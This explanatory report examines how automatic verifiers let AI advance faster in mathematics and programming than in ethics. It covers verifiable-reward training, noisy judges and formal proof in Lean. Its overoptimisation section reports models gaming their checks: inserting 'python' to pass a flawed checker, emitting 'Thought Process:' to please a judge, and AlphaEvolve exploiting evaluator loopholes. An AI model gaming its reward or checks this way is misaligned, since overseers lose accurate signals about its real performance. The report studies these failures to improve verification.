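# Why AI speeds up mathematics and programming more than ethics: the role of automatic verifiers

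## What is an automatic verifier, and which fields have one?

An automatic verifier is a computer program that checks whether a proposed answer to a problem is acceptable, without a person judging each one. A program that checks a completed sudoku is a simple example. Proof assistants such as Lean are far more powerful verifiers, which check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Programmers use verifiers daily when they run tests on new code.

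*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) describes recent AI gains as sharply concentrated in mathematics with checkable answers, code with executable tests, and formal proof, all of which have automatic verifiers. Ethics has none. For example, no test suite can check the claim that people alive today owe something to people who will live in the year 2500. Whether this lack explains why AI has sped up mathematics and programming more than ethics is a separate question, since the fields also differ in other ways.

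### Finding an answer and checking it

A generator is a person, program or AI model that proposes answers. A verifier, or checker, decides whether a proposed answer is acceptable. A journal referee is a verifier, but not an automatic one.

The most important generators at present are language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the question and everything it has written so far. The choice is partly random, so the same question can produce many different answers. Developers can easily collect a thousand attempts at one problem and use a verifier to pick out the good ones. They also use verifiers in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour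 becomes more likely. When an automatic verifier supplies the score, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

*Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) defines the ideal verifier as a procedure, Verify(*x*, *y*), that always finishes and returns 1 if *y* is a valid solution to the problem *x* and 0 otherwise. Such a verifier never accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one, but real verifiers make both kinds of error. *Veritas* (2026) compared two sets of checking programs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that an AI carries out at the command line. The benchmark's official checkers more often accepted wrong solutions, while AI-written checkers mainly rejected correct ones. The share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts is its false acceptance rate.

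A verifier can check an answer without being given the solution in advance. In *RLVE* (2025), a collection of training exercises for language models, the sudoku checker tests whether a grid obeys the rules instead of comparing it with a stored solution, because a puzzle may have several solutions.

The generation-verification gap is the difference in effort between producing an answer and checking it. In principle, anyone who has a verifier can also generate answers by proposing candidates one after another and testing each. The gap is therefore the effort of the search, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out. The P versus NP question, a famous open problem in computer science, is whether clever methods can always avoid that search. If the verifier only judges quality approximately, this method raises the expected quality of the answer but doesn't guarantee a good one.

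How much easier it is to check a solution than to find one varies from task to task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) had language models check their own and other models' solutions. Checking brought larger gains on sudoku, 3-SAT and two sets of mathematics problems than on the study's other tasks. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a certain kind of logical formula. A proposed solution to a sudoku or a 3-SAT formula is quick to check, however long it took to find.

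Language models also show a gap between recognising a fact and producing it. A model may do better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?" To find the source of this gap, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained four families of open models on invented facts. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. But when the researchers changed a fact, the models gave the new answer while still confirming the old one, which is a flaw in a verifier.

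Davidson and colleagues distinguish this factual gap from a computational one, as in sudoku, and an aesthetic one, as when people recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to write it. Moral argument looks most like the aesthetic case. Many readers can tell a good argument from a bad one without being able to improve the bad one, and no measurement settles their disagreements.

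### What makes a task easy to check

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, listed five properties that make it easier to train an AI on a task:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: checks on many solutions can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
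5. Continuous reward: the checker can rank many solutions to one problem, beyond passing or failing each.

Wei derives the "verifier's law" from these. Under this law, the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

"Law" overstates this claim. Nobody has a scale for verifiability, so the proportion can't be measured, and the prediction that AI will solve certain tasks can't be proven false without a deadline. Elsewhere in the essay, Wei does predict that any solvable problem with all five properties will be solved within the next few years, which could turn out to be false.

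The essay's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also remarks that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The sample therefore contains almost no tasks that are hard to check, so it cannot show that AI improves more slowly on those. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Subhabrata Majumdar, 2026) compares the two kinds of task on a small scale. Wherever the best models' scores had levelled off on mathematics benchmarks with exact verifiers, they were near the maximum, while on most writing benchmarks they had levelled off well below it. That fits the verifier's law, but a writing score depends on the grader, so a low plateau may partly reflect the grading.

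Reddy M and Karmakar set three requirements for a verifier. It must be sound, meaning that its acceptances track the truth. It must take far fewer resources to run than generating a candidate does. And it must be robust under optimisation, so that a generator trained against it cannot systematically collect reward for false claims. Wei's list has no counterpart to robustness, which matters because a check can work well until someone learns to exploit it. For example, a teacher who marks essays by their vocabulary may rank an ordinary class quite well, but not after the students learn how they are marked.

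Reddy M and Karmakar argue that verifiers meet all three demands only where the rules are formal, as in proof checking, program execution and games. They argue that every substitute, whether a human rater or an AI judge (a model that grades another model's answers), fails on robustness under enough pressure. Their experiments suggest that the degree of failure varies, since a stronger AI judge held up significantly better than a weak one on short programming problems.

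### A ladder of checks

Many kinds of check fall between a proof checker and a reader's opinion. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, sorts them into eight tiers. It orders the tiers by whether passing the check guarantees that the claim is true, and by whether a system can pass without establishing the claim.

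The tiers rank checks by how hard they are to influence. Sound formal verifiers are in Tier I, followed by executable tests (II), physical instruments and simulators (III), grounding in cited sources (IV), and stand-in measures such as learned reward models (V). Human expert judgement ranks below automated tests, in Tier VI, because a fluent but mistaken argument can mislead an expert. Below it are weak signals such as agreement among several AI agents (VII) and a model's own opinion (VIII).

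Ding and colleagues place theorem proving in Tier I and coding in Tier II. Their ladder does not list the other tasks below, so this report places them using their two criteria.

| Task | Who or what checks it | Tier | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | A program tests the rules | I | Nothing |
| Formal proof | A proof assistant checks each step | I | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
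| Competition answer with a key | A program compares the answer with the key | II | Whether the reasoning was sound |
| Code with tests | A program runs the tests | II | What the code does in cases the tests omit |
| Claim that a diet improves health | Researchers run a trial over years | III | Whether the result holds for other people |
| Long essay | Readers check the sources and judge the argument | IV and VI | Whether the sources support the conclusion |
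| Claim about what we owe future people | Philosophers judge the argument | VI | Whether the claim is true |

Some tasks are easy to verify because somebody did work beforehand. Wei notes that checking a competition answer is trivial with an answer key, and that a good set of test cases does the same for code. However, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) writes in *LLM verification* that it is easy to verify that code passes a specific test but hard to verify that it fulfils its specification, which is usually what the customer wanted.

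A single piece of work can also belong to several tiers, because the ladder ranks checks and each claim in the work has its own. For example, a paper might argue that governments should spend more on preventing disasters in the distant future. A program can check its arithmetic, and historians and scientists can check its sources, but its premise that people's welfare counts equally whenever they are born has no check above Tier VI. Ding and colleagues warn that readers tend to extend the credibility of the best-checked part to the rest, so they may accept a doubtful moral premise because the paper's equations are correct.

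The ladder doesn't separate hard-to-check questions that have a right answer from those that don't. Majumdar does so using a task's reliability ceiling, *R\** = *I*(*X*;*Y*) / *H*(*Y*), the share of the uncertainty about the target output *Y* that the input *X* resolves. The shortfall has two parts, 1 − *R\** = *δ*ᵣ + *δ*ᵤ. More information can remove *δ*ᵣ, as further tests can help a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis. Nothing can remove *δ*ᵤ, which comes from matters of taste with no fixed value. Majumdar calls tasks with a positive *δ*ᵤ unverifiable, and the examples include creative writing and open-ended advice.

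Claiming that ethical questions have no determinate answers would take a side in an old dispute. Philosophers who believe in moral facts would say that the question about future people has a determinate answer, but that people lack a reliable way to confirm it. The practical problem is much the same on either view, because no program can grade the answer.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" domains, they check whether a clear measurement improved, such as a model's error in predicting text. In "normal science", they ask fuzzier questions, such as whether a hypothesis fits the data, but experiments or formal methods constrain the answers. In "conceptual research", they rely mostly on thinking and arguing, as in philosophy, one of Carlsmith's central examples. These categories depend on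 how the work is evaluated, not on how much insight it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it falls outside conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

Carlsmith thinks humanity has a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research, citing widespread and persistent disagreement, but also gives reasons to expect better. Philosophers often agree on which work is good even when they disagree on the answers, AI models were already better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates when Carlsmith wrote the essay, and conceptual research doesn't require waiting for experiments.

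Mathematics falls in different places in the two schemes. A human referee's reading of an informal proof is a Tier VI check, the same tier as a philosopher's reading of an argument in ethics. But Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science, because humans have historically done decently well at judging whether a piece of mathematics is correct. Mathematicians reached agreement for centuries without an automatic verifier, so the lack of one cannot fully explain why philosophers disagree.

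### When checking costs more than making

Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. In one of Wei's examples, adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. Other tasks take longer to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. Wei quotes Brandolini's law, that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it.

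*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses the term "shaky verification" for fields where the ability to make things has run ahead of the ability to check them. It cites thalidomide, a drug that chemists synthesised before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. Cunningham similarly expects that machine-generated text can harm communication wherever readers struggle to verify what they receive.

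John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, that checking a solution is not always easier than finding one. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The conclusion people often draw from P versus NP, that checking is easier than finding, therefore applies only to problems where checking is easy. Wentworth calls this narrower version "rather a less impressive claim".

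The post then gives the counterexample that writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops.

One commenter objected that "verify", in the theory behind P and NP, means checking a proof that comes with the answer. Someone who asks for a program that stops can also ask for a proof that it does, and reject any submission whose proof is too hard to follow. Another commenter gave the example of a buyer who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall. The buyer may be unable to tell whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies, but can ask for a taller one. On this view, people delegate successfully all the time, and reviewing a paper is still easier than writing one.

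Wentworth replied that the trouble begins when the supplier is, in effect, trying to fool the buyer. A claim that software is secure covers every possible input, and an attacker needs only one hole. The commenter with the sand agreed that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, but added that a particular hole is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. AI systems could therefore help people check the work of other AI systems.

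Where proofs exist, the commenters have the stronger argument, because demanding a proof shifts the work onto the generator. But their remedy requires a checker who can recognise a good proof and is free to reject anything unclear. These conditions are not fully met in ethics. A philosopher who rejected every argument with a disputable premise would reject nearly all of them, and could not replace the question about future people with an easier one.

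A later post by Wentworth, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, comes closer to the moral case. It contrasts Wentworth's views with those of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who is more optimistic about verification. If an AI gave Wentworth a purported mathematical proof that a certain fridge was the best one by Wentworth's own long-term values, Wentworth could not check it, because Wentworth does not understand those values well enough to tell right assumptions about them from wrong ones. A commenter replied that the dispute was over whether checking is easier than making, not whether it is easy. For example, finding out whether a chair is comfortable takes less work than building one. That is fair, but a buyer can judge a chair comfortable and still get a sore neck from it a month later.

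A reader or a program can check that the conclusion of a moral argument follows from its premises, but the disagreement is mostly about the premises. An AI model can write a fluent argument about future people in under a minute, and a careful philosopher may need a day to work out what is wrong with it. If ethics is among the fields where work is hardest to check, what does extra AI labour do there?

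## How does cheap checking turn computing power into better answers?

When a verifier takes little computation to run, developers can use more computing power to get better answers, both while training a model and when the finished model works on a new problem.

Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, treats both as search. At answer time, the system searches for an answer that passes the check. In training, developers search for a model whose answers to a whole set of problems pass. Answer-time search needs a check that works on the problem being solved, but training can use checks on old problems. For example, a program can mark a competition problem only if it has the answer key, and keys exist for old problems but not for new ones. The old keys are enough for training, because a model that has practised on thousands of old problems often does better on a new one.

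In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes training as practice and names three conditions for it. The task must be resettable, so that the model can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can score each attempt. His conclusion is close to Wei's verifier's law, and he adds that a model's ability at tasks that don't meet these conditions has to come from imitation or from skills that happen to carry over from other tasks.

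Moral philosophy meets two of these conditions about as well as mathematics does, and lacks only the automated score. A model can start a new essay on duties to future people at any time and write thousands of them in a day.

### One round of training

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, trace the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to the training recipe for Tülu 3, a family of open language models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 then made the method popular, and most open reasoning models now rely on it. DeepSeek-R1 used an update rule called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). One round on a competition problem works like this:

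1. The model writes a group of attempts at the problem, say eight.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt and compares it with the key. It awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose that two of the eight are right.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation: *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / *σ*. Here the mean is 0.25 and *σ* is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
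4. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Tokens in the right attempts become slightly more likely and tokens in the wrong attempts slightly less likely, in proportion to the scores.

In symbols, step 4 moves the parameters by a small multiple of the sum of *A*ᵢ ∇log *π*(*y*ᵢ | *x*), where *π*(*y*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability that the model writes attempt *y*ᵢ when given problem *x*, and ∇log *π* is the direction that raises this probability fastest. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) describes the usual version, which also includes clipping. Once a token has become a set amount more or less likely than when the model wrote the attempt, clipping stops the rule from pushing it further in that direction.

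No person reads the attempts, so developers can run millions of them. The drawback is that the reward depends only on the final answer. If a mistaken step happened to lead to the right number, that step becomes more likely too.

Under this rule, the model learns nothing when all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, because every score is then zero, as *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out for software tasks. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives a general formula in which the learning signal scales with √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The signal is strongest at *p* = 0.5 and about sixteen times weaker at *p* = 0.001, where more than 99% of groups of eight contain no right answer. Training therefore works best on problems that the model already solves some of the time.

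Random rewards have raised one model's test scores, but this gives little reason to think that training works without a verifier. When researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open mathematics model, with random rewards, its accuracy on a standard set of 500 competition problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. But Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards did little for other families of models, and that the gains largely vanished on a newer competition. The model had probably seen many of the 500 problems before, since it could reconstruct more than half of them from partial text. On a benchmark whose problems had not leaked into the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Researchers still dispute why random rewards raised the model's scores.

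### Searching at answer time

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example of search at answer time. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works and reports tests on 67 mathematical problems. The user supplies an evaluator, a program that runs any candidate and gives it a numerical score. AlphaEvolve starts from a few simple programs. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the high-scoring ones become the starting point for the next generation. The language model never changes, and *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that the whole discovery process involves no training on the target problem.

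Suppose a mathematician wants a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles and no loops of length four. The traditional method is to start with a random network and change one link at a time, keeping the changes that help. AlphaEvolve instead searches for programs. In its usual mode, each program is itself a search method that gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best network it can. Calling a language model takes much more time and computing power than checking one network, but a single call can produce a program that tests millions of networks, using little computing power for each.

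Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on most of the 67 problems and beat it on several. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. On one fairly easy problem, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a small language model many times, which cost a few dollars in total. A more capable model needed about half as many calls. On a harder problem, the small model could not find the most elaborate constructions.

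AlphaEvolve did best where the score rose smoothly as the search approached a solution. One problem asks how many cylinders can all touch one another. Counting the touching pairs gives a search little guidance, because cylinders that almost touch score no better than cylinders that are far apart. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster. Georgiev and colleagues add that AlphaEvolve is probably unsuited to problems that require a deep new insight, and that it always did much better when an expert on the problem used it.

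The same loop works outside mathematics wherever someone can write the evaluator. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), which covers the system's first year, reports that the system found better rules for managing a computer's cache in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. On a problem in running electricity grids, the system raised the share of cases in which a model found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. The company has an interest in presenting the system well, but engineers can measure these results.

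### What a few false acceptances do

The simplest way to use more computing power when answering a question is to make many attempts and keep whatever passes the verifier. Suppose that each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right and that the verifier is perfect. The chance that 5,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%, so the extra computing power raises the success rate from 0.1% to about 99%.

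Now suppose the verifier also accepts 1% of wrong answers. Of the 5,000 attempts, about 5 are right, and the verifier accepts about 50 of the 4,995 wrong ones. Only 5 of the 55 accepted answers, or 9%, are right. With ten times as many attempts, the verifier accepts about 50 right answers and 500 wrong ones, so the share that is right is still 9%.

| Attempts | Chance that an attempt is right | False acceptance rate | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
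|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 50 | 500 | 9% |
| 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 5 | 0.5 | 91% |
| 5,000 | 1 in 100 | 1% | 50 | 50 | 50% |

A better verifier or a better generator raises the share. More attempts do not. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right, *τ* the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. An attempt passes with probability *s* = *τp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If the system submits one accepted answer at random, the chance that it submits a right one after *N* attempts is

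(*τp* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

The second factor is the chance that anything passes at all, and it approaches 1 as *N* grows. The first factor doesn't depend on *N*, so it caps the success rate. With the numbers above, success rises from 0.1% with one attempt to 6% with 100 and 9% with 500, and the remaining 4,500 attempts add almost nothing. Even so, the weak verifier makes the model about ninety times more reliable.

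False rejections do much less damage than false acceptances. A verifier that rejects half of all right answers but never accepts a wrong one needs 10,000 attempts instead of 5,000 to reach the same 99%. This is why proof checkers work so well with language models. A checker may reject a good proof for a trivial slip, but the model can try again.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Benjamin Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University showed the ceiling with programming problems. They had models write programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then tested the passing programs much more thoroughly. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests. As a result, some weak models could not match a single attempt by a strong one, however many attempts they made. When the researchers also penalized each wrong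 program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

The calculation for 5,000 attempts also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which Iyengar shows can be far from true. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solved competition problems from a benchmark called MATH 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. With many more attempts, the share of problems with at least one right answer reached 98%. But when the system submitted its most common answer to each problem, its accuracy leveled off near 43%, because the right answer was often not the most common one.

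If two verifiers each accept 1% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, only 0.01% of wrong answers get past both. Requiring both to accept an answer then raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 9% to 91%. But AI judges rarely make independent mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems got past at least six of eight AI judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which nine leading AI judges carried about as much information as two independent votes.

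AI judges can also have high error rates. On the same 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, while an AI judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If only 1 in 1,000 attempts at a problem were right, about 0.25% of the answers accepted by a judge with those error rates would be right, which is only slightly better than the 0.1% with no judge.

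### Choosing the best of many with a noisy judge

Many judges give a score instead of a pass or a fail, and the system submits the candidate with the highest score. How much does this improve the answers if the scores are only partly accurate?

Reddy M and Karmakar answer this for a simple model. Let *G* be the true quality of a candidate and *P* the judge's score for it. Both follow a normal distribution, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is *ρ*. True quality then splits into two parts,

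*G* = *ρP* + √(1 − *ρ*²) *Z*,

where *Z* is everything about the candidate's quality that the score doesn't capture. *Z* has mean 0 and is independent of *P*. The system picks the candidate with the highest *P*. Since it ignores *Z* when choosing, the winner's *Z* is 0 on average. The winner's expected quality is therefore *ρ* times its expected score:

E[*G* of the winner] = *ρ* × E[highest *P* among *N*].

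With a perfect judge, *ρ* = 1 and the gain is E[highest *P*]. A judge with correlation *ρ* therefore gives exactly *ρ* times that gain, for any number of candidates.

Reddy M and Karmakar checked this by simulation, with 20,000 trials for each setting. With 4,096 candidates and *ρ* = 0.5, the noisy judge achieved 50.2% of the perfect judge's gain. The perfect judge picks a candidate about 3.6 standard deviations above average, and the noisy judge picks one about 1.8 above.

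A judge with *ρ* = 0.5 gets half the gain of a perfect judge, and making up the other half takes many more candidates. The expected maximum grows only like √(2 ln *N*), so each further improvement needs a much larger pool. To match a perfect judge choosing among 16 candidates, this judge needs roughly 2,800. The paper also gives a simpler formula, *N*^(1/*ρ*²), which gives 65,536. Its experiments showed that this formula holds only for enormous *N* and overstates the number of candidates needed at practical sizes by up to 24 times.

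The *ρ* rule breaks down outside the normal model, where it can overestimate or underestimate a judge's results. In an artificial programming task, a judge with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 0.32 of the perfect judge's result at *N* = 4,096. A real AI judge of code had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the true scores but achieved 0.74 of the perfect judge's result at *N* = 32. Selection depends on whether the judge puts good candidates at the very top, which an ordinary correlation doesn't measure. A version of the rule based on rankings predicted the AI judge's results to within about 4%.

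Applying any version of the rule to moral arguments would require knowing *ρ*, and measuring *ρ* requires knowing the true quality of a sample of arguments. Philosophers could measure how well an AI judge agrees with them, but that gives the judge's correlation with their opinions, not with true quality. If their opinions are only loosely related to the truth, selecting strongly for agreement with them mostly finds arguments that philosophers like.

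### Overoptimisation

In the normal model, a poor judge wastes computing power but never makes the result worse, because expected quality keeps rising with *N*. Real judges can make the result worse through overoptimisation, which happens when a system optimises an imperfect score so heavily that the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

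The classic experiments are in OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The paper studies reward models, which developers train on human preferences between pairs of answers and then use to score new answers. Collecting enough human judgements to measure the effect would have cost too much, so the researchers used one large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of the humans. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" models on most of those comparisons. They then optimised answers against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the answer it scored highest out of *n*, and scored the results with the gold model.

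The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed the curve *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the proxy and *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones. (*d*² is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-*n* is about ln *n* − 1.) The gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it with *n* up to 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, reached higher gold scores before the decline.

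Random noise alone can't easily explain the fall. If a proxy's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selection partly favours answers whose noise happens to be high, but quality still rises. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise had a different distribution or something besides noise was involved. One likely cause is that a proxy makes consistent errors, which hard optimisation finds.

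Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in their evaluators, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". For example, an evaluator meant to confirm that a function is positive everywhere may test it only at sample points. The search can then settle on a function that scores well but is negative between those points.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the amount of optimisation, measured by the same divergence that Gao and colleagues used. Once *K* passes log *M*, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. Collecting more human judgements raises that limit slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the best possible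 gain by only about 40%. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve in training methods that use preference data without a separate reward model, so removing the reward model doesn't solve the problem.

Training can tolerate a surprising amount of error if the errors are random. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write short Python programs and reversed the test results for some groups of attempts. Reversing 20% of the groups lowered the model's score by less than one percentage point on average, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two, though both differences were smaller than the uncertainty. Training still works because, under the GRPO rule, reversing a group's results exactly reverses its scores. If this happens 20% of the time, the average update is still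 in the right direction, at 60% of full strength. When an AI judge replaced the tests, however, the size of the judge mattered a lot. The model's best score was 0.871 with a large judge and 0.704 with a small one, compared with 0.900 with real tests.

Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their 58 studies that what matters most is whether the model can find and repeat the error. In one experiment they describe, researchers altered a checker so that it also accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to include the word, and its real success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the loophole worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. In another experiment, an AI judge tended to approve answers with a certain kind of opening, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

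A judge's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong generator's, because the strong generator's mistakes were more convincing.

One remedy is to keep correcting the judge with real results. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a small language model for 400 steps on short programming problems, using a learned reward model as the judge. They also tracked a real score, which measured how well the programs ran. With a fixed judge, the real score rose to 0.617 and then fell to 0.063 as the model began writing very short, useless programs that the judge rated highly. In a second run, the researchers ran 10% of the new programs every 25 steps and retrained the judge on the outcomes. The final real score was 0.397, not far from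 the 0.460 they got by running every program. When the corrections came from another AI judge instead, the score was 0.288.

These results come from single runs of a small model, but their order makes sense. Checking a tenth of the answers properly recovered most of the benefit of checking them all, and a second opinion from an AI recovered less. For moral arguments, a developer could get a second opinion from an AI or a philosopher, but has no program to check even a tenth of them properly.

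## How has AI sped up mathematics, and what do proof checkers leave out?

Proof assistants give mathematicians an automatic check that moral philosophers lack. But it is unclear how much of AI's recent success in mathematics comes from that check, because many of the best-known results were entered into a proof assistant only after the AI had produced them.

### A proof that a program can check

Lean, the most popular proof assistant among AI developers, is a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems. This Lean proof shows that the sum of two even numbers is even:

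```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state the theorem. If *a* and *b* are natural numbers, *a* is twice some number *m*, and *b* is twice some number *n*, then *a* + *b* is twice some number *k*. (The symbol ∃ means "there exists".) The last three lines are the proof. The first two take *m* and *n* from the assumptions, and the third gives *m* + *n* as the value of *k*. The word `omega` calls a procedure for simple arithmetic, which confirms that *a* + *b* = 2(*m* + *n*).

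If the final line gave *m* + *n* + 1 instead, `omega` would fail and Lean would reject the proof with an error message. Lean also turns every proof into a chain of elementary steps, which a small program called the kernel checks. A bug in a helper procedure such as `omega` therefore can't get a false theorem past the kernel.

An AI model receives a formal statement and writes a proof, or just the next line of one. Lean either accepts it or returns an error message, which the model can see when it tries again. Ding and colleagues list several families of models produced by this kind of training and search, including DeepSeek-Prover, Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover. Some systems also generate their own conjectures and try to prove them, which gives them a nearly endless supply of practice. Because Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof, extra attempts remain useful.

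### From formal proofs to prose

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean at every stage. In July 2024 the company announced that AlphaProof and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, had together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. They solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. To train AlphaProof, the developers used a language model to translate about a million problems into tens of millions of formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. In the contest, it kept training on variations of the hardest problems while trying to solve them. People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

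A year later, at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini worked without a proof assistant. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the students' time limit. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's proofs, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's.

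These models still learned from feedback, but for proofs in prose it had to come from something less exact than Lean. Alexander Wei, one of the OpenAI researchers, wrote at the time that Olympiad proofs are long and hard to verify, and that progress on them meant going beyond clear-cut verifiable rewards. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described one way to do this. To build DeepSeekMath-V2, it trained an AI judge on proofs that experts had graded, then used the judge's scores to train a prover, which also reached gold level on the 2025 problems.

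An imperfect judge was therefore enough to teach a model to write good arguments, at least in mathematics. But the judge learned from experts who nearly always agree on whether a proof is complete, an advantage that a judge of moral arguments would not have.

### How people checked the results of 2026

In 2026 AI systems moved from contest problems to famous open questions. Five of the best-known results differ in how people came to trust them.

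| Result | What the AI produced | Who or what checked it | Did an automatic checker guide the search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow can "blow up" (Navier–Stokes) | A prose proof, then a Lean version | Lean | No |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | A fast algorithm and a proof of its speed | Lean | Unclear |
| Some operators have no invariant subspace | An example and a five-page proof | Researchers, then proof checkers | Probably not |
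| The Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions | A short counterexample | Anyone with algebra software | Possibly |
| The unit distance conjecture is false | A prose proof | Nine mathematicians | Probably not |

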